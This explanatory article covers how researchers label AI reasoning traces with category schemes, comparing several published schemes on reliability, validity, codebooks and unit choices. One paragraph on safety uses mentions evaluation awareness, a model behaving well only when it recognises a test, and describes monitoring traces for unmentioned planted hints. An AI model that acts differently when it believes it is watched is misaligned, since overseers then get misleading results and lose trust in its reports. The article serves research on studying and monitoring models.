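# How reliable are the category schemes used to label AI reasoning traces?

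## What it means to label a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, also called a "chain of thought", is the text that an AI model writes while it works on a task, before or alongside its final answer. Developers now train many large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write long traces because doing so helps the models solve harder problems. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, gives the length of a trace as a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

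Much of a trace reads like a person thinking on paper, with false starts, restatements of the question and checks of the arithmetic. So researchers have begun to study traces much as social scientists study interviews or newspaper articles. They split the text into pieces, give each piece a label from a fixed list, count the labels and draw conclusions about how the model reasons. Those conclusions depend on the labels being reliable.

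### A labelled example

Suppose a model must find the larger of two consecutive odd numbers that add up to 56. The invented trace below is far shorter than a real one and has a label on each sentence.

| Sentence | Label | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| The problem asks for the larger of two consecutive odd numbers with a sum of 56. | Read | It restates the question. |
| Consecutive odd numbers differ by 2, so if the smaller is n, the larger is n + 2. | Analyze | It works out a relationship. |
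| I'll write the sum as an equation and solve it. | Plan | It announces the next step. |
| n + (n + 2) = 56, so 2n = 54 and n = 27. | Implement | It carries out that step. |
| Hmm, wait. | Monitor | It marks a hesitation. |
| The question wants the larger number, so that's 29, and 27 + 29 is indeed 56. | Verify | It checks the answer. |

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, used these six labels and a seventh, Explore, for guesses and tentative ideas. A list of labels like this is a category scheme, though papers often call it a taxonomy. A coder, which may be a person or another language model, assigns the labels. A unit is the stretch of text that receives a label.

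The first five sentences are easy to label, but the last one is not. It repeats part of the question, which sounds like Read, then produces a new number, which sounds like Implement, and only then checks anything. Real traces contain many sentences like this, and a coder who must pick one label needs a rule for them. That rule belongs in the codebook, the written instructions that define each category and settle borderline cases.

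### Where the practice comes from

Labelling text and counting the labels, which social scientists call content analysis, is much older than AI. In *Validity in content analysis* (1980), the communication scholar Krippendorff traced the method to journalists' debates over the quality of the mass media and said it was already at least 75 years old. He later defined it in a textbook as "a research technique for making replicable and valid inferences from texts" (quoted in Reiter's *Content Analysis Framework*, 2023). An inference can be replicable without being valid, as the section on reliability and validity below explains.

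Content analysts distinguish manifest content, which a coder can read directly from the words, from latent content, which a coder has to infer. *Analyzing the Social Construction of Media Claims*, a paper on teaching media literacy in social problems classes, gives the number of people quoted in an article as an example of manifest content and the article's political slant as an example of latent content. Some studies deliberately record only manifest content. *A quantitative content analysis of UK newsprint coverage of proposed legislation*, which examined press reports on a plan to ban smoking in cars carrying children, did so on the grounds that this suits the search for trends across a large sample.

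The word "wait" in a reasoning trace is manifest, but whether the sentence around it expresses doubt is latent. Most of the labels in the table above are closer to latent, since a coder who writes Verify is judging what the sentence is for. This is a problem because, as Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, a text's meaning arises only when someone reads it, and different people can read it differently. Content analysts write long codebooks to narrow the range of readings.

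The other precursor is the think-aloud study, in which people say what is going through their minds while they solve a problem. Mid-twentieth-century psychologists distrusted such reports, largely because of behaviourism, which held that psychology should study only observable behaviour. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed treating the recorded words as data, like reaction times and eye movements, without assuming that the words describe the speaker's thinking accurately. They also distinguished speech produced during the task from answers to questions asked afterwards. Those answers depend on memory, and after many trials people remember little about how they handled any one of them. A reasoning trace looks more like speech during the task, but this resemblance does not establish whether it reports the model's real reasoning.

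Alan Schoenfeld, a researcher in mathematics education, applied the method to students. His slides *Learning to Think Mathematically* describe two students who had to find the triangle of largest area that fits in a circle. They guessed that it should be equilateral and began computing its area. Twenty minutes later they were still computing, and they could not tell Schoenfeld how knowing the area would help them. Schoenfeld drew such attempts as timelines, with activities like reading, exploring and verifying down one side and minutes along the bottom. A timeline makes it easy to see when a student spends the whole session on one activity. The two students had trouble with self-regulation, which is Schoenfeld's term, in his long review of the field *Learning to think mathematically*, for keeping track of how the work is going and changing course if it is going badly.

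Li and colleagues took their labels from Schoenfeld's work, which was based on hundreds of hours of tape. Labeling a model's reasoning trace requires no recording, because the trace is already text.

### From categories to conclusions

In a labelling study, researchers choose the categories, write the codebook, cut the traces into units, label the units, measure how far the coders agree, count the labels and draw a conclusion. The project by Li and colleagues is a convenient example because it is small and the team describes most of these steps.

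The researchers collected traces that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote while answering mathematics questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. They drafted a guidebook, and two of them tested it on five traces each. They found ambiguities and revised the definitions and examples. They then divided the traces into both paragraphs and sentences, because a model can make a plan in the middle of a long check, and a single layer of labels would miss either the plan or the check. Three coders, trained until their agreement reached a set level, labelled the remaining traces. The final set contains 38 traces, with 915 paragraphs and 3,087 sentences.

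The team then counted how often each label follows each other label and found, for instance, that Implement often comes after Plan. They concluded from these counts that the model's behaviour shows "a strong alignment with human behaviors".

The table holds counts from one model's traces and none from people, so the comparison with humans relies on the general picture in Schoenfeld's theory. It also relies on every earlier step. If the guidebook had not said how to label sentences like the last one in the invented trace, some coders would have chosen Implement and others Verify, and the amount of checking in the final table would have depended partly on who did the labelling. Researchers cannot see this in a finished table of counts, so they have to look for it separately by measuring agreement.

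### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which independent coders, or repeated runs of the same machine coder, give the same labels to the same text. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, splits it into three properties. Stability means that a coder who labels the same text again makes the same choices. Replicability means that different coders with the same instructions make the same choices. Accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard, which researchers seldom have. Krippendorff therefore recommends replicability as the usual measure, but insists that coders work alone, using only the written instructions. Coders who discuss hard cases first will agree more often, but their agreement is weak evidence that a stranger could use the codebook.

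Validity is the degree to which a label measures what its name describes. High reliability does not guarantee validity. Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability*, a teaching text for software researchers, gives the extreme example of two coders who label every item "bug fix" and so agree 100% of the time, whether or not the labels are correct.

In a more realistic case, a team wants to know how often models correct themselves, but its coders keep disagreeing about which sentences count. The team changes the codebook so that coders apply the label Self-correction to every sentence that contains the word "wait" and to no others. Agreement rises to 100%, but the coders are now agreeing only about whether a word is present. They have to label "The average wait at the clinic is 12 minutes" as a self-correction and leave out "No, that should be 29". If the team then publishes a chart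 of self-correction by model, the chart will show how often each model writes "wait".

Everyone in this example worked carefully, and tightening the rules is the standard remedy for low agreement. But Baden and colleagues warn that researchers who press it too far end up "buying reliability at the cost of validity". They also argue that some texts support more than one reading. When careful coders disagree about such a text, they argue, the disagreement is information about the text, though content analysts usually treat disagreement as error and agreement as a precondition for validity. The last sentence of the invented trace may be one of these texts, because it both computes and checks, and a coder could reasonably choose either label.

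If they are right, a low agreement score has at least two possible causes, a poor codebook or an ambiguous text, and we can't distinguish them from the score alone. This doesn't make a high score any more trustworthy, since the "wait" rule would still get 100%.

### What researchers use the labels for

The largest use so far is comparing models. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, had 15 models solve 100 mathematics problems. Their method, ThinkARM, used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to label all 410,991 sentences of the output. For example, in the output of Phi-4, an ordinary model that answers without a long trace, 64% of the text was labeled Implement and 0.2% Explore. For Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of the same model trained to reason at length, the figures were 38% and 12%.

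The same study used labels to explain success and failure. After a stretch of exploring, the model more often turned to monitoring or fresh analysis in correct solutions, and more often continued calculating or stopped in incorrect ones. This is an association, and a hard problem might produce both the second pattern and the wrong answer.

Labels also help people who want shorter traces, since every token costs money and takes time. Li and colleagues examined several methods for making reasoning more efficient and found that they mostly remove the checking and the loops back to earlier steps, which a developer who looked only at the length of the traces would miss.

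Safety researchers look for different things in a trace. One is a statement that the task looks like a test, which is a sign of what the field calls evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will get misleadingly good results. Researchers also check whether the trace mentions everything that influenced the answer. If a researcher plants a hint in the question and the model's answer follows it, a coder can record whether the trace mentions the hint. Developers also read traces for safety in daily operation. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists the monitoring of agents' reasoning steps among the company's layers of defence. A labelling error here can mean a missed warning, which is worse than a small inaccuracy in a chart.

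### Which traces outsiders can read

Most of the traces in this research come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Whoever runs the model sees everything it writes. Li and colleagues chose DeepSeek-R1 for their SAT study because they could obtain its traces. The ThinkARM researchers had full traces from DeepSeek-R1 and other open models, but only final answers from OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

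The difference in access affects the results. Explore made up about 1% of the visible text from o3-mini, against 9% for DeepSeek-R1. But o3-mini's visible text averaged only about 1,000 tokens per problem, compared with more than 9,000 for DeepSeek-R1, and any other exploring it did would have been in the part that nobody outside OpenAI could see. The 1% figure therefore doesn't show that o3-mini hardly explores.

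By late 2026, access to the reasoning of the leading commercial models had not improved, and in one case it had narrowed. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary. *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Anthropic's newer models hide the summary too unless the user asks for it, and they may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of GPT-5.5 and offers optional summaries. A guide from Vercel, a company that gives programmers access to many developers' models, describes a summary option for the newer GPT-6 Astra as well.

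Google's position is a little less clear. Google describes the thought summaries of its Gemini models as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". Google Cloud's *Thinking* says one of its tools shows the "full thinking process", but further down the page it calls what the tool displays a summary.

Access to a model's complete reasoning trace depends more on how the model is released than on which company made it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the complete trace of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models do not offer this.

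A summary is a poor substitute for the raw trace when counting labels. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, which Anthropic says keeps the key ideas. That may be enough for a user who wants to follow the argument. But a summarizer is likely to drop hesitations, repeated checks and abandoned attempts, so a coder who labelled the summary would partly be measuring the summarizer's style. Developers can label the raw traces of their own models, but outsiders cannot repeat that labelling on the same text, so they have no way to test whether the labels are replicable for the most capable commercial models.

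## Where the categories come from and how they differ

Some teams take their labels for reasoning traces from a theory of human problem-solving. Others write their own after reading many traces, or have a machine propose them. Many of the resulting lists share labels such as "verification" and "backtracking", but the definitions differ enough to change how often each label is counted.

### Borrowing from a theory

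Li and colleagues used seven labels on their SAT traces. Six come from Schoenfeld's original scheme for dividing students' problem-solving sessions into episodes, and the seventh, Monitor, comes from later versions of that scheme. The ThinkARM researchers added an eighth label for models, Answer, which covers sentences that state the final result.

Borrowed labels already have a meaning, so a researcher who finds exploring in a model's trace can draw on decades of work on exploring in students. But Schoenfeld designed the theory for different material. An episode on one of his timelines could last many minutes, whereas Li and colleagues applied the same names to single sentences. A student who explores for 20 minutes does plenty of arithmetic along the way, and a coder who works sentence by sentence would label most of that arithmetic Implement. The percentage of exploring on a student's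 timeline therefore measures something different from the percentage in a model's trace.

Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive behaviors that enable self-improving reasoners*, also fixed their list in advance, but it has only four entries. These are verification, backtracking, setting sub-goals and backward chaining, which means working from the desired result towards the starting point. Most of a trace fits none of them, since ordinary calculation has no label. A coder who uses Schoenfeld's episodes has to place every sentence somewhere, while a coder who uses the four behaviours only has to spot the ones on the list. (A much longer borrowed list, with 28 cognitive elements, comes up in the section on labels for goals and self-monitoring.)

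### Reading the traces first

Social scientists call the second method open coding. The researcher reads without a fixed list of categories, notes what each passage seems to be doing, groups similar notes and writes a definition for each group. The labelling itself begins only after these steps.

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) examined 100 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. The R1 traces had more expressions of doubt, more invented test cases and more changes of direction. The team settled on six labels: initializing, deduction, adding knowledge, example testing, uncertainty estimation and backtracking.

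The team's purpose influenced the list, because they wanted behaviours that they could strengthen or weaken by adding a steering vector (a fixed set of numbers) to the model's internal state while it wrote. Behaviours that distinguish reasoning models from ordinary ones suited this best, so the team left initializing and deduction, which ordinary models also do, out of the steering experiments. They do not claim that the list is complete.

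*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) then adapted this scheme for mathematics. Its eight categories are problem setup, plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation, uncertainty management, result consolidation, self checking and final answer emission. Backtracking, previously a separate category, now falls under uncertainty management, along with expressions of confusion and re-evaluation of earlier steps.

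That merger matters for the study's best-known result. Bogdan and colleagues restarted a model's reasoning 100 times at each sentence to see how much the sentence affected the final answer. Sentences in plan generation and uncertainty management had the largest effects. In the abstract, they describe the influential sentences as typically "planning or backtracking sentences". The data support the claim about uncertainty management, but that category also includes plain confusion, so they don't show that backtracking in particular has a large effect. For the same reason, the category's 14.0% share of the labels isn't the rate of backtracking.

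### Having a machine propose the list

Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, object that researchers who fix their categories in advance will tend to find what their theories predict. Their alternative, LOT (short for LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy), builds a list by comparing two models:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3, reads two traces that different models wrote for the same question. It describes how they differ and gives each difference a name and a definition.
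2. Llama then labels further traces with these features, recording either whether each feature occurs or how often.
3. A simple statistical classifier uses the labels to guess which model wrote each trace.
4. When the classifier guesses wrong, Llama reads the troublesome pair and proposes more features. The cycle stops after 20 rounds without a change, or when it reaches a cap on the number of traces.

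The team gave the models code names, such as "Omelet" for Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, so that Llama would not rely on its prior associations with them. LOT distinguished models with 80% to 100% accuracy when they differed substantially in size, family or specialisation. It also identified behaviour that few researchers would have thought to list. Seed-Coder, a model trained to reason about programming, wrote a Python function to solve a mathematics problem in about 20% of cases.

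But LOT lists only differences between models. If two models check their arithmetic equally often and in the same way, nothing would lead LOT to list checking, however common it is in the traces. The list may also change when LOT compares a different pair of models.

In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) started from the wording of the traces rather than a model's description of them. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 models and looked at the first three words of each sentence, ignoring numbers and symbols. They kept an opening if it consisted of common words and appeared in at least 100 traces and three sets of test questions. That left 5,464 openings, such as "let me check". A program converted each opening into numbers that represent its meaning and sorted the openings into seven groups. A language model then named the groups Initiating, Qualifying, Grounding, Inferring, Hypothesizing,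 Backtracking and Constraining. To label a new trace, the program looks up its sentence openings in a table. Each recognised opening starts a new unit, which runs until the next recognised opening.

The lookup gives the same labels every time, so it is perfectly reliable, like the rule about the word "wait" in the previous section. Its validity is less certain. In the example trace that Lee and colleagues print, the lookup labels "Therefore, the possible integer roots are the factors of −14" as Hypothesizing and "Therefore, the only integer roots are 1 and −2" as Qualifying, though most people would call both inferences. Two of the 12 models also belong to Anthropic's Claude 4 generation, which returns summaries, although Lee and colleagues describe all 12 as exposing their raw reasoning. A summarizer therefore probably wrote some of the openings.

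A third machine method uses the model's internal representations. While a language model writes, it represents each position in the text as a long row of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of entries and rebuilds each row from a few of them. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one with 2,048 entries on the rows from the end of each reasoning step, without specifying which behaviours to look for. To interpret the entries, they chose three categories (reflection, backtracking and other), had GPT-5 label the steps with them, and checked which entries were most active for each label.

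The final case, *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026), combines machine labelling with manual grouping. GPT-4o-mini suggested a label for each of 6,897 steps without being given a list to choose from. It produced 162 different labels for one model's traces and 179 for those of another, QwQ-32B. The researchers then merged these by hand into 13 categories. Their examples show how much this merging can affect the final scheme. They put "Confirmation" under Verification for the first model but under Self-Talk for QwQ-32B. They also put "Plan of Action" under Self-Talk, so the finished scheme has no category for planning.

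### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | How the team made it | Categories | Unit | Labels per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenfeld's episodes, as Li and colleagues used them | Theory | 7 (8 in ThinkARM) | Sentence, with a second layer for paragraphs | One |
| Gandhi's four behaviours, as Chen and colleagues applied them | Chosen in advance | 4 | Whole trace or sentence | Several per trace, at most one per sentence |
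| Venhoff and colleagues | Reading traces | 6 | Sentence, split if it mixes behaviours | One |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Adapted from Venhoff's | 8 | Sentence | One in the paper's main text, "one or more" in the prompt |
| LOT, by Chen and colleagues | Machine comparison of two models | Open, about 18 in a test | Whole trace or sentence | Several per trace, at most one per sentence |
| Lee and colleagues | Machine grouping of sentence openings | 7 | Stretch from one recognised opening to the next | One |
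| Zhang and colleagues | Machine dictionary, human categories | 3, including "other" | Step ending in a line break | One |
| Belkhiter and colleagues | Machine labels, merged by hand | 13 | Step ending in a line break | One |

Percentages from different rows are hard to compare even when the category names match. "Backtracking, 10%" could mean 10% of sentences, of stretches between recognised openings, or of traces.

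### One correction under seven schemes

Suppose a model writes, "Wait, 3 times 7 is 21, not 18. Let me recompute." It has noticed an arithmetic error and is about to redo one multiplication, but it has not changed its method for solving the problem. The table gives the label that seems to fit under each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Treatment of backtracking | Likely label | Counts as backtracking? |
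|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenfeld's episodes | No such category | Verify, then Plan | No |
| Gandhi's four behaviours, in the wording of Chen and colleagues | "abandoning failing approaches" | Verification | No |
| Venhoff and colleagues | "The model decides to change its approach" | Deduction | No |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Part of uncertainty management: "re-evaluating, including backtracking" | Uncertainty management, perhaps with self checking | Not counted separately |
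| Lee and colleagues | "Signals potential error and prepares to restart" | Backtracking, then Initiating | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | "explicitly retract/pivot, proposing an alternative strategy" | Reflection | No |
| Belkhiter and colleagues | No such category | Verification | No |

Some of these labels are close calls. Deduction is a poor fit under the scheme of Venhoff and colleagues, chosen mainly because no other category fits better. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe backtracking more loosely, as a return to intermediate steps during a revision, and the example would fit that description. In their printed sample, GPT-4o labels "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that *displays* cities" as backtracking, where the model rethinks one clue in a riddle. A machine coder using their prompt might well label the arithmetic slip as backtracking too.

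The schemes of Lee and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues conflict more directly, because they tend to put sentences with the same opening word in different categories. "Wait" is among the most common openings in Lee's Backtracking group, and "alternatively perhaps" is among the most common in Hypothesizing. Zhang's team also tried labelling by keyword, and their table lists "Wait" under reflection and "Alternatively" under backtracking.

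Lee and colleagues give a rough measure of how much the definition matters. They took 1,294 passages that their method had labelled Backtracking, from answers to graduate-level science questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge how much the model was revising in each. The judge's instructions include an example almost identical to the sentence above, in which correcting 18 to 21 counts as a local revision, meaning one that leaves the overall approach unchanged. The judge classed 85.4% of the passages as local revisions, 12.8% as reopening a part of the problem, and only 1.6% as replacing the strategy.

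If two teams labeled these same passages, a team that counted any signal of error as backtracking would report 1,294 cases, while a team that required a new strategy would report about 21, even though both had followed their codebooks correctly. The exact ratio, roughly 60 to 1, depends on a single machine judge, and a strict coder would also find changes of strategy in passages that Lee's method labels something else. Even if the judge had missed nine out of ten changes of strategy, the first team's count would still be about six times the second's.

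The definition can also affect whether backtracking looks desirable. *CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) trained models to infer explanations from incomplete evidence and treated more backtracking as a sign of better reasoning. Lee and colleagues found backtracking more often in incorrect traces than in correct ones. The tasks differed, so both results may be right. But the results can't show whether models should backtrack more until someone applies one definition to both sets of traces.

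### Few categories or many

A short list of categories is easier to learn and leaves fewer boundaries to dispute, but it can hide differences. For example, one model might express doubt 12 times and abandon its approach twice, while another expresses doubt twice and abandons its approach 12 times. Separate labels would show this difference, but a scheme that combines both behaviors under "uncertainty management" counts 14 instances for each model.

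Belkhiter and colleagues tested how merging categories affects a program meant to save tokens by stopping a model that keeps checking an answer it has already found. The program counts the steps that restate the problem or recall a definition and the steps that verify or conclude, and it ends the reasoning when the first kind makes up a small enough share of the two combined. They merged their 13 categories into six, then four, three and two, and the balance between accuracy and tokens saved barely changed, though the 13-category and six-category versions did slightly better.

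Two categories are enough for a program that stops a model early, because it only needs to know whether a step is typical of the period before the model finds the answer or the period after. This is little evidence that two categories would suit other uses. Merging the categories would hide the steps that a study of how models recover from mistakes needs to identify.

Chen and colleagues compared LOT's features with Gandhi's four behaviours on a task where detail had more chance to matter, which was identifying which of two models had written a trace. When the models were Qwen3 models of different sizes, LOT was more accurate by 11.7% on average. On one set of mathematics problems, however, the four behaviours were about as accurate for most pairs.

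The way the coder recorded the labels sometimes mattered more than the length of the list. On graduate-level science questions, recording only whether each of the four behaviours was present distinguished AceReason-Nemotron from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus with 50% accuracy, no better than chance. LOT's longer list raised accuracy to 75%, while counting how often each of the four behaviours occurred raised it to 93%. LOT with counts reached 100%. But for the same two models on a code-understanding test, switching to counts lowered accuracy with the four behaviours from 86% to 65%.

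Long lists also pose a practical problem because some categories rarely occur. Bogdan and colleagues left some of the rare categories out of their charts, and final answer emission accounts for 0.7% of the labels in their data. Rare categories made it hard for Belkhiter and colleagues to train a small classifier on all 13 of their categories, so they trained it on three broad classes instead.

There is little evidence for any particular number of categories. Belkhiter's team defends 13 by citing a later study from Venhoff's group, which favoured 10 to 20. Lee and colleagues preferred seven, but they compared only six to 11, so they didn't test most of the 10-to-20 range. When in doubt, it is safer to start with too many categories, because a researcher can merge two labels later without rereading the traces but has to reread them to split one.

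### Are machine-made categories less arbitrary?

The argument for machine-made lists is that they come from the traces rather than from a researcher's expectations. If so, repeating the procedure should give much the same list. Chen and colleagues ran LOT five times on one pair of models, changing only the random seed. The runs produced 93 features, which fell into 17 groups of similar meaning. Most groups contained features from at least four of the five runs, and only one group came from a single run.

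So LOT's lists are fairly stable, at least for one pair of models on one test. But all five runs used the same Llama model and the same instructions, which are less open than the method's name suggests. They give verification, backtracking, backward chaining and sub-goal setting as examples of reasoning behaviour. These are the four behaviours in Gandhi's fixed list, which LOT is supposed to improve on. The instructions tell Llama to treat the examples only as guidelines, and it did go beyond them, with features about Python and circular reasoning. Still, starting every run with the same four suggestions will make the runs agree more than they would without them. A harder test would remove the examples and use a different language model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explored the effect of the model they chose.

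Lee and colleagues call their method unsupervised, meaning that it learns from unlabelled text, but people chose to use three opening words, set the thresholds and limited the number of groups to between six and 11. The team chose seven by measuring how well the labels for each number of groups agreed with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used Cohen's kappa, which scores agreement beyond chance. Seven groups scored 0.693, eight scored 0.611 and nine scored 0.648. If the traces divided naturally into seven groups, one would expect the scores to fall steadily on either side of seven, but nine groups scored higher than eight.

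The team also tested stability by asking a language model to name and describe the groups 30 times, with different example sentences. The descriptions were similar each time, but the groups themselves stayed fixed, so the test shows only that a model describes a given group consistently. It doesn't show whether another reasonable way of dividing the sentences would have produced the same seven groups.

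Belkhiter and colleagues support their scheme differently, by training a classifier to predict some of their labels from the text. It did well, whereas a classifier trained on randomly shuffled labels failed. This is a weak test because it only rules out labels that have nothing to do with the text, so a scheme that labelled every step containing "wait" as Self-correction would pass easily.

Machine methods have two advantages over a researcher reading traces by hand. The choices behind them are written down as prompts, thresholds and code, so a sceptic can change one and run the procedure again. They can also process tens of thousands of traces and detect patterns that a reader of 100 would miss. Neither advantage shows that the categories exist in the traces independently of the method used to find them.

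If the categories came from the traces themselves, different machine methods should produce similar lists from similar traces. ReasonOps and TRACES both used QwQ-32B's solutions to competition mathematics problems, but only the ReasonOps list has a category for backtracking.

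## Writing the codebook and cutting the trace into units

Besides naming the categories, researchers have to write a codebook that explains how to label text that fits more than one category, and choose a rule for cutting the trace into units that each get a single label. Both decisions can change the category counts.

### What goes into a codebook

Content analysts expect every category to have a definition, rules for what it includes and excludes, and at least one example. They also expect a rule for ties. The table gives an invented entry for the label Verify.

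| Part of the entry | Invented wording | A case it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The model tests a result that it already has. | "So n = 27" is not Verify, because the result is new. |
| Include | Putting an answer back into the equation, or repeating a sum to see whether it matches. | "Putting n = 27 back in gives 56" is Verify. |
| Leave out | Announcing a check without carrying it out. | "Let me double-check that" is not Verify on its own. |
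| Example | "27 + 29 is indeed 56." | Coders can compare a doubtful sentence with it. |
| Tie rule | If a sentence both produces a result and tests it, choose Verify. | "So that's 29, and 27 + 29 is indeed 56" is Verify. |

The tie rule determines the label for the hard-to-label last sentence of the invented trace in the first section. A team could just as sensibly write the opposite rule and count less checking, so readers need to know which rule it used.

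The codebook also needs a residual category for text that fits nowhere else. Without one, coders have to force that text into categories where it doesn't belong. The team should test the finished codebook on text that nobody used while writing it.

### From one line to "not this if"

The instructions in trace-labelling studies often fall well short of this. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind LOT) uses 17 categories in five groups and explains each in about a line. It explains Branch Changing as "Abandon the current reasoning path and explore a new or contrasting approach" and Strategy Regulation as "Adjust the overall problem-solving strategy based on reflection or feedback."

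Suppose a model gets stuck and decides to try another formula. Chen and colleagues give almost exactly this case as their example of Strategy Regulation, but it fits their explanation of Branch Changing just as well. The two categories belong to different groups, Reflection and Suggestion, so a coder who picks the wrong one changes the totals for the five groups as well as the 17 categories.

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, wrote a much more detailed prompt. They wanted to know how training a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, had changed its reasoning. GPT-5.4 labelled each step with one of eight categories. Most of the definitions end with a rule that begins "Not this if" and names the category to use instead. The table applies the prompt's rules to invented borderline cases.

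| Borderline text | The doubt | Rule in the prompt | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x = 4 fails the second condition." Then, as a new step, "So I'll drop this and try substitution." | Is all of this checking, or all of it backtracking? | Verification covers only the check, and the change of direction after it is backtracking. | Verification, then backtracking |
| "The area of the triangle is ½ × 6 × 4 = 12." | Is an intermediate result a sub-goal? | It counts as a sub-goal only if the model announces the target before working on it. | Forward reasoning |
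| "We want n² to be divisible by 12, so n must be a multiple of 6." | Is this an ordinary deduction? | Working out what a variable must satisfy from the desired result is backward chaining. | Backward chaining |
| "As I found above, the area is 12." | Is this reasoning at all? | A step whose claim has already appeared becomes "other". | Other |

A one-line definition would leave most of these decisions to the coder, but the longer prompt still has gaps. When a step does two things, the coder must choose "the most dominant behavior", but the prompt doesn't define dominance. One coder might go by word count and another by importance to the solution.

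*SHAPE of Thinking* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids ties by allowing several labels per unit. Its scheme covers mathematical strategies, such as working backwards or trying special cases. In one trace, a model tested its counting method on a few small ranges of numbers. Coders disagreed about whether the model was exploring particular cases, confirming a result by another route or simplifying the problem, and after discussion they kept all three labels. Keeping several labels preserves more information than choosing one, but percentages then describe shares of labels rather than units.

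A more serious problem is that the Apriel-Reasoner prompt defines "other" as a step that repeats an established result, whereas a category with that name normally collects whatever fits nowhere else. Pardinas and colleagues call this category "non-productive" and describe its fall from 21.4% of steps to 14.2% after training as the most notable difference between the two models. If GPT-5.4 also used "other" for steps it could not place, those figures would include them.

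The prompt also requires GPT-5.4 to review its labels and change any step whose conclusion has already appeared to "other", even if the step looks like verification. But a successful check normally ends by confirming a conclusion already in the trace. A coder who followed this instruction literally would move many successful checks into "other" and leave mostly failed ones under verification. The instruction also conflicts with the definition of "other", which excludes steps that add new verification.

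A clear rule can still be contentious. Chen and colleagues print a trace in which the model calculates a term as −216/7 at step 125 and repeats it at step 559. They label the repetition Information Organisation and report that successful traces contain more of this category. Under the Apriel-Reasoner rules, step 559 would count as non-productive. The coders within each team could agree perfectly on how to label this step, and the two teams would still disagree about whether it was useful.

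### Revising the rules

First drafts of codebooks often work badly, even when they have all the recommended parts. For *Graphing the Everyday*, Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had just described their daily routines to a voice assistant. Two of the researchers wrote 27 codes for the interviews, each with a definition, rules for inclusion and exclusion, and an example. They then separately labelled a fifth of the 221 statements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.32 out of a possible 1.

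The two researchers went through every disagreement and clarified the definitions and the boundaries between codes. They then labelled a different tenth of the statements, and kappa rose to 0.71.

A tenth of 221 is about 22 statements, fewer than the number of codes, so the second test can't have covered the whole codebook. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from about 0.5 to 0.9. Agreement probably did improve, but its final level is uncertain. The first author later audited 29% of the second author's labels, which gave a kappa of 0.79. If the first author reviewed those labels instead of labeling independently, that figure probably overstates their agreement.

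Sometimes the categories need to change. Sammour, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Listening to the Workforce*, studied construction workers' attitudes to safety in Reddit posts and comments. At first their coders marked each of eight attitudes as favourable, unfavourable or absent. Agreement on the first 50 items, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.45 to 0.62. When the team examined the disagreements, they found "unfavourable" covered very different people, such as a worker who wears a harness only for fear of being fired and a worker who refuses to wear one. They replaced the three options with 34 specific codes, and alpha reached 0.85 on the 250 items used for development.

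Agreement rose despite the longer list, perhaps because the new codes described things that were easy to find in the text. But the coders also gained practice and discussed their disagreements between rounds, so the new codes may not account for all of the increase.

They also adopted five written rules along the way:

- Label sarcasm by what the writer means.
- Treat a rhetorical question as a statement.
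- If the writer's attitude changes within a post, label the final one.
- If the writer reports someone else's opinion, label the writer's stance towards it.
- Use "absent" when the writer doesn't address a topic, not when the writer seems neutral.

Reasoning traces raise similar problems. A model may write "Is that right?" and move on without checking anything. It may write "Maybe 28. No, 29", which a coder could label as a guess, a correction or an answer. If the question contains the words "verify that", the model may repeat them without verifying anything. A codebook needs rules for these cases, and a team usually discovers which rules it needs only by labelling real text and arguing about the labels.

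These arguments are the reason for testing on fresh text. If Jayasiriwardene and colleagues had relabelled their first batch, they would have remembered how they settled many of the cases, and kappa would partly have measured their memory. A researcher who adjusts a prompt until a language model matches the human labels on a sample also needs fresh text for the test. Sammour and colleagues therefore kept separate sets of 250 items for writing the codebook, 450 for testing their machine coder, and 1,100 in reserve for work on the prompt.

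Coders who have discussed the codebook can't show that a stranger could use it, even when they code new text. Testing it with a language model comes closer, because the model's only instructions are in the prompt. Sammour and colleagues copied their five rules into the prompt for this reason.

### What helps a machine coder

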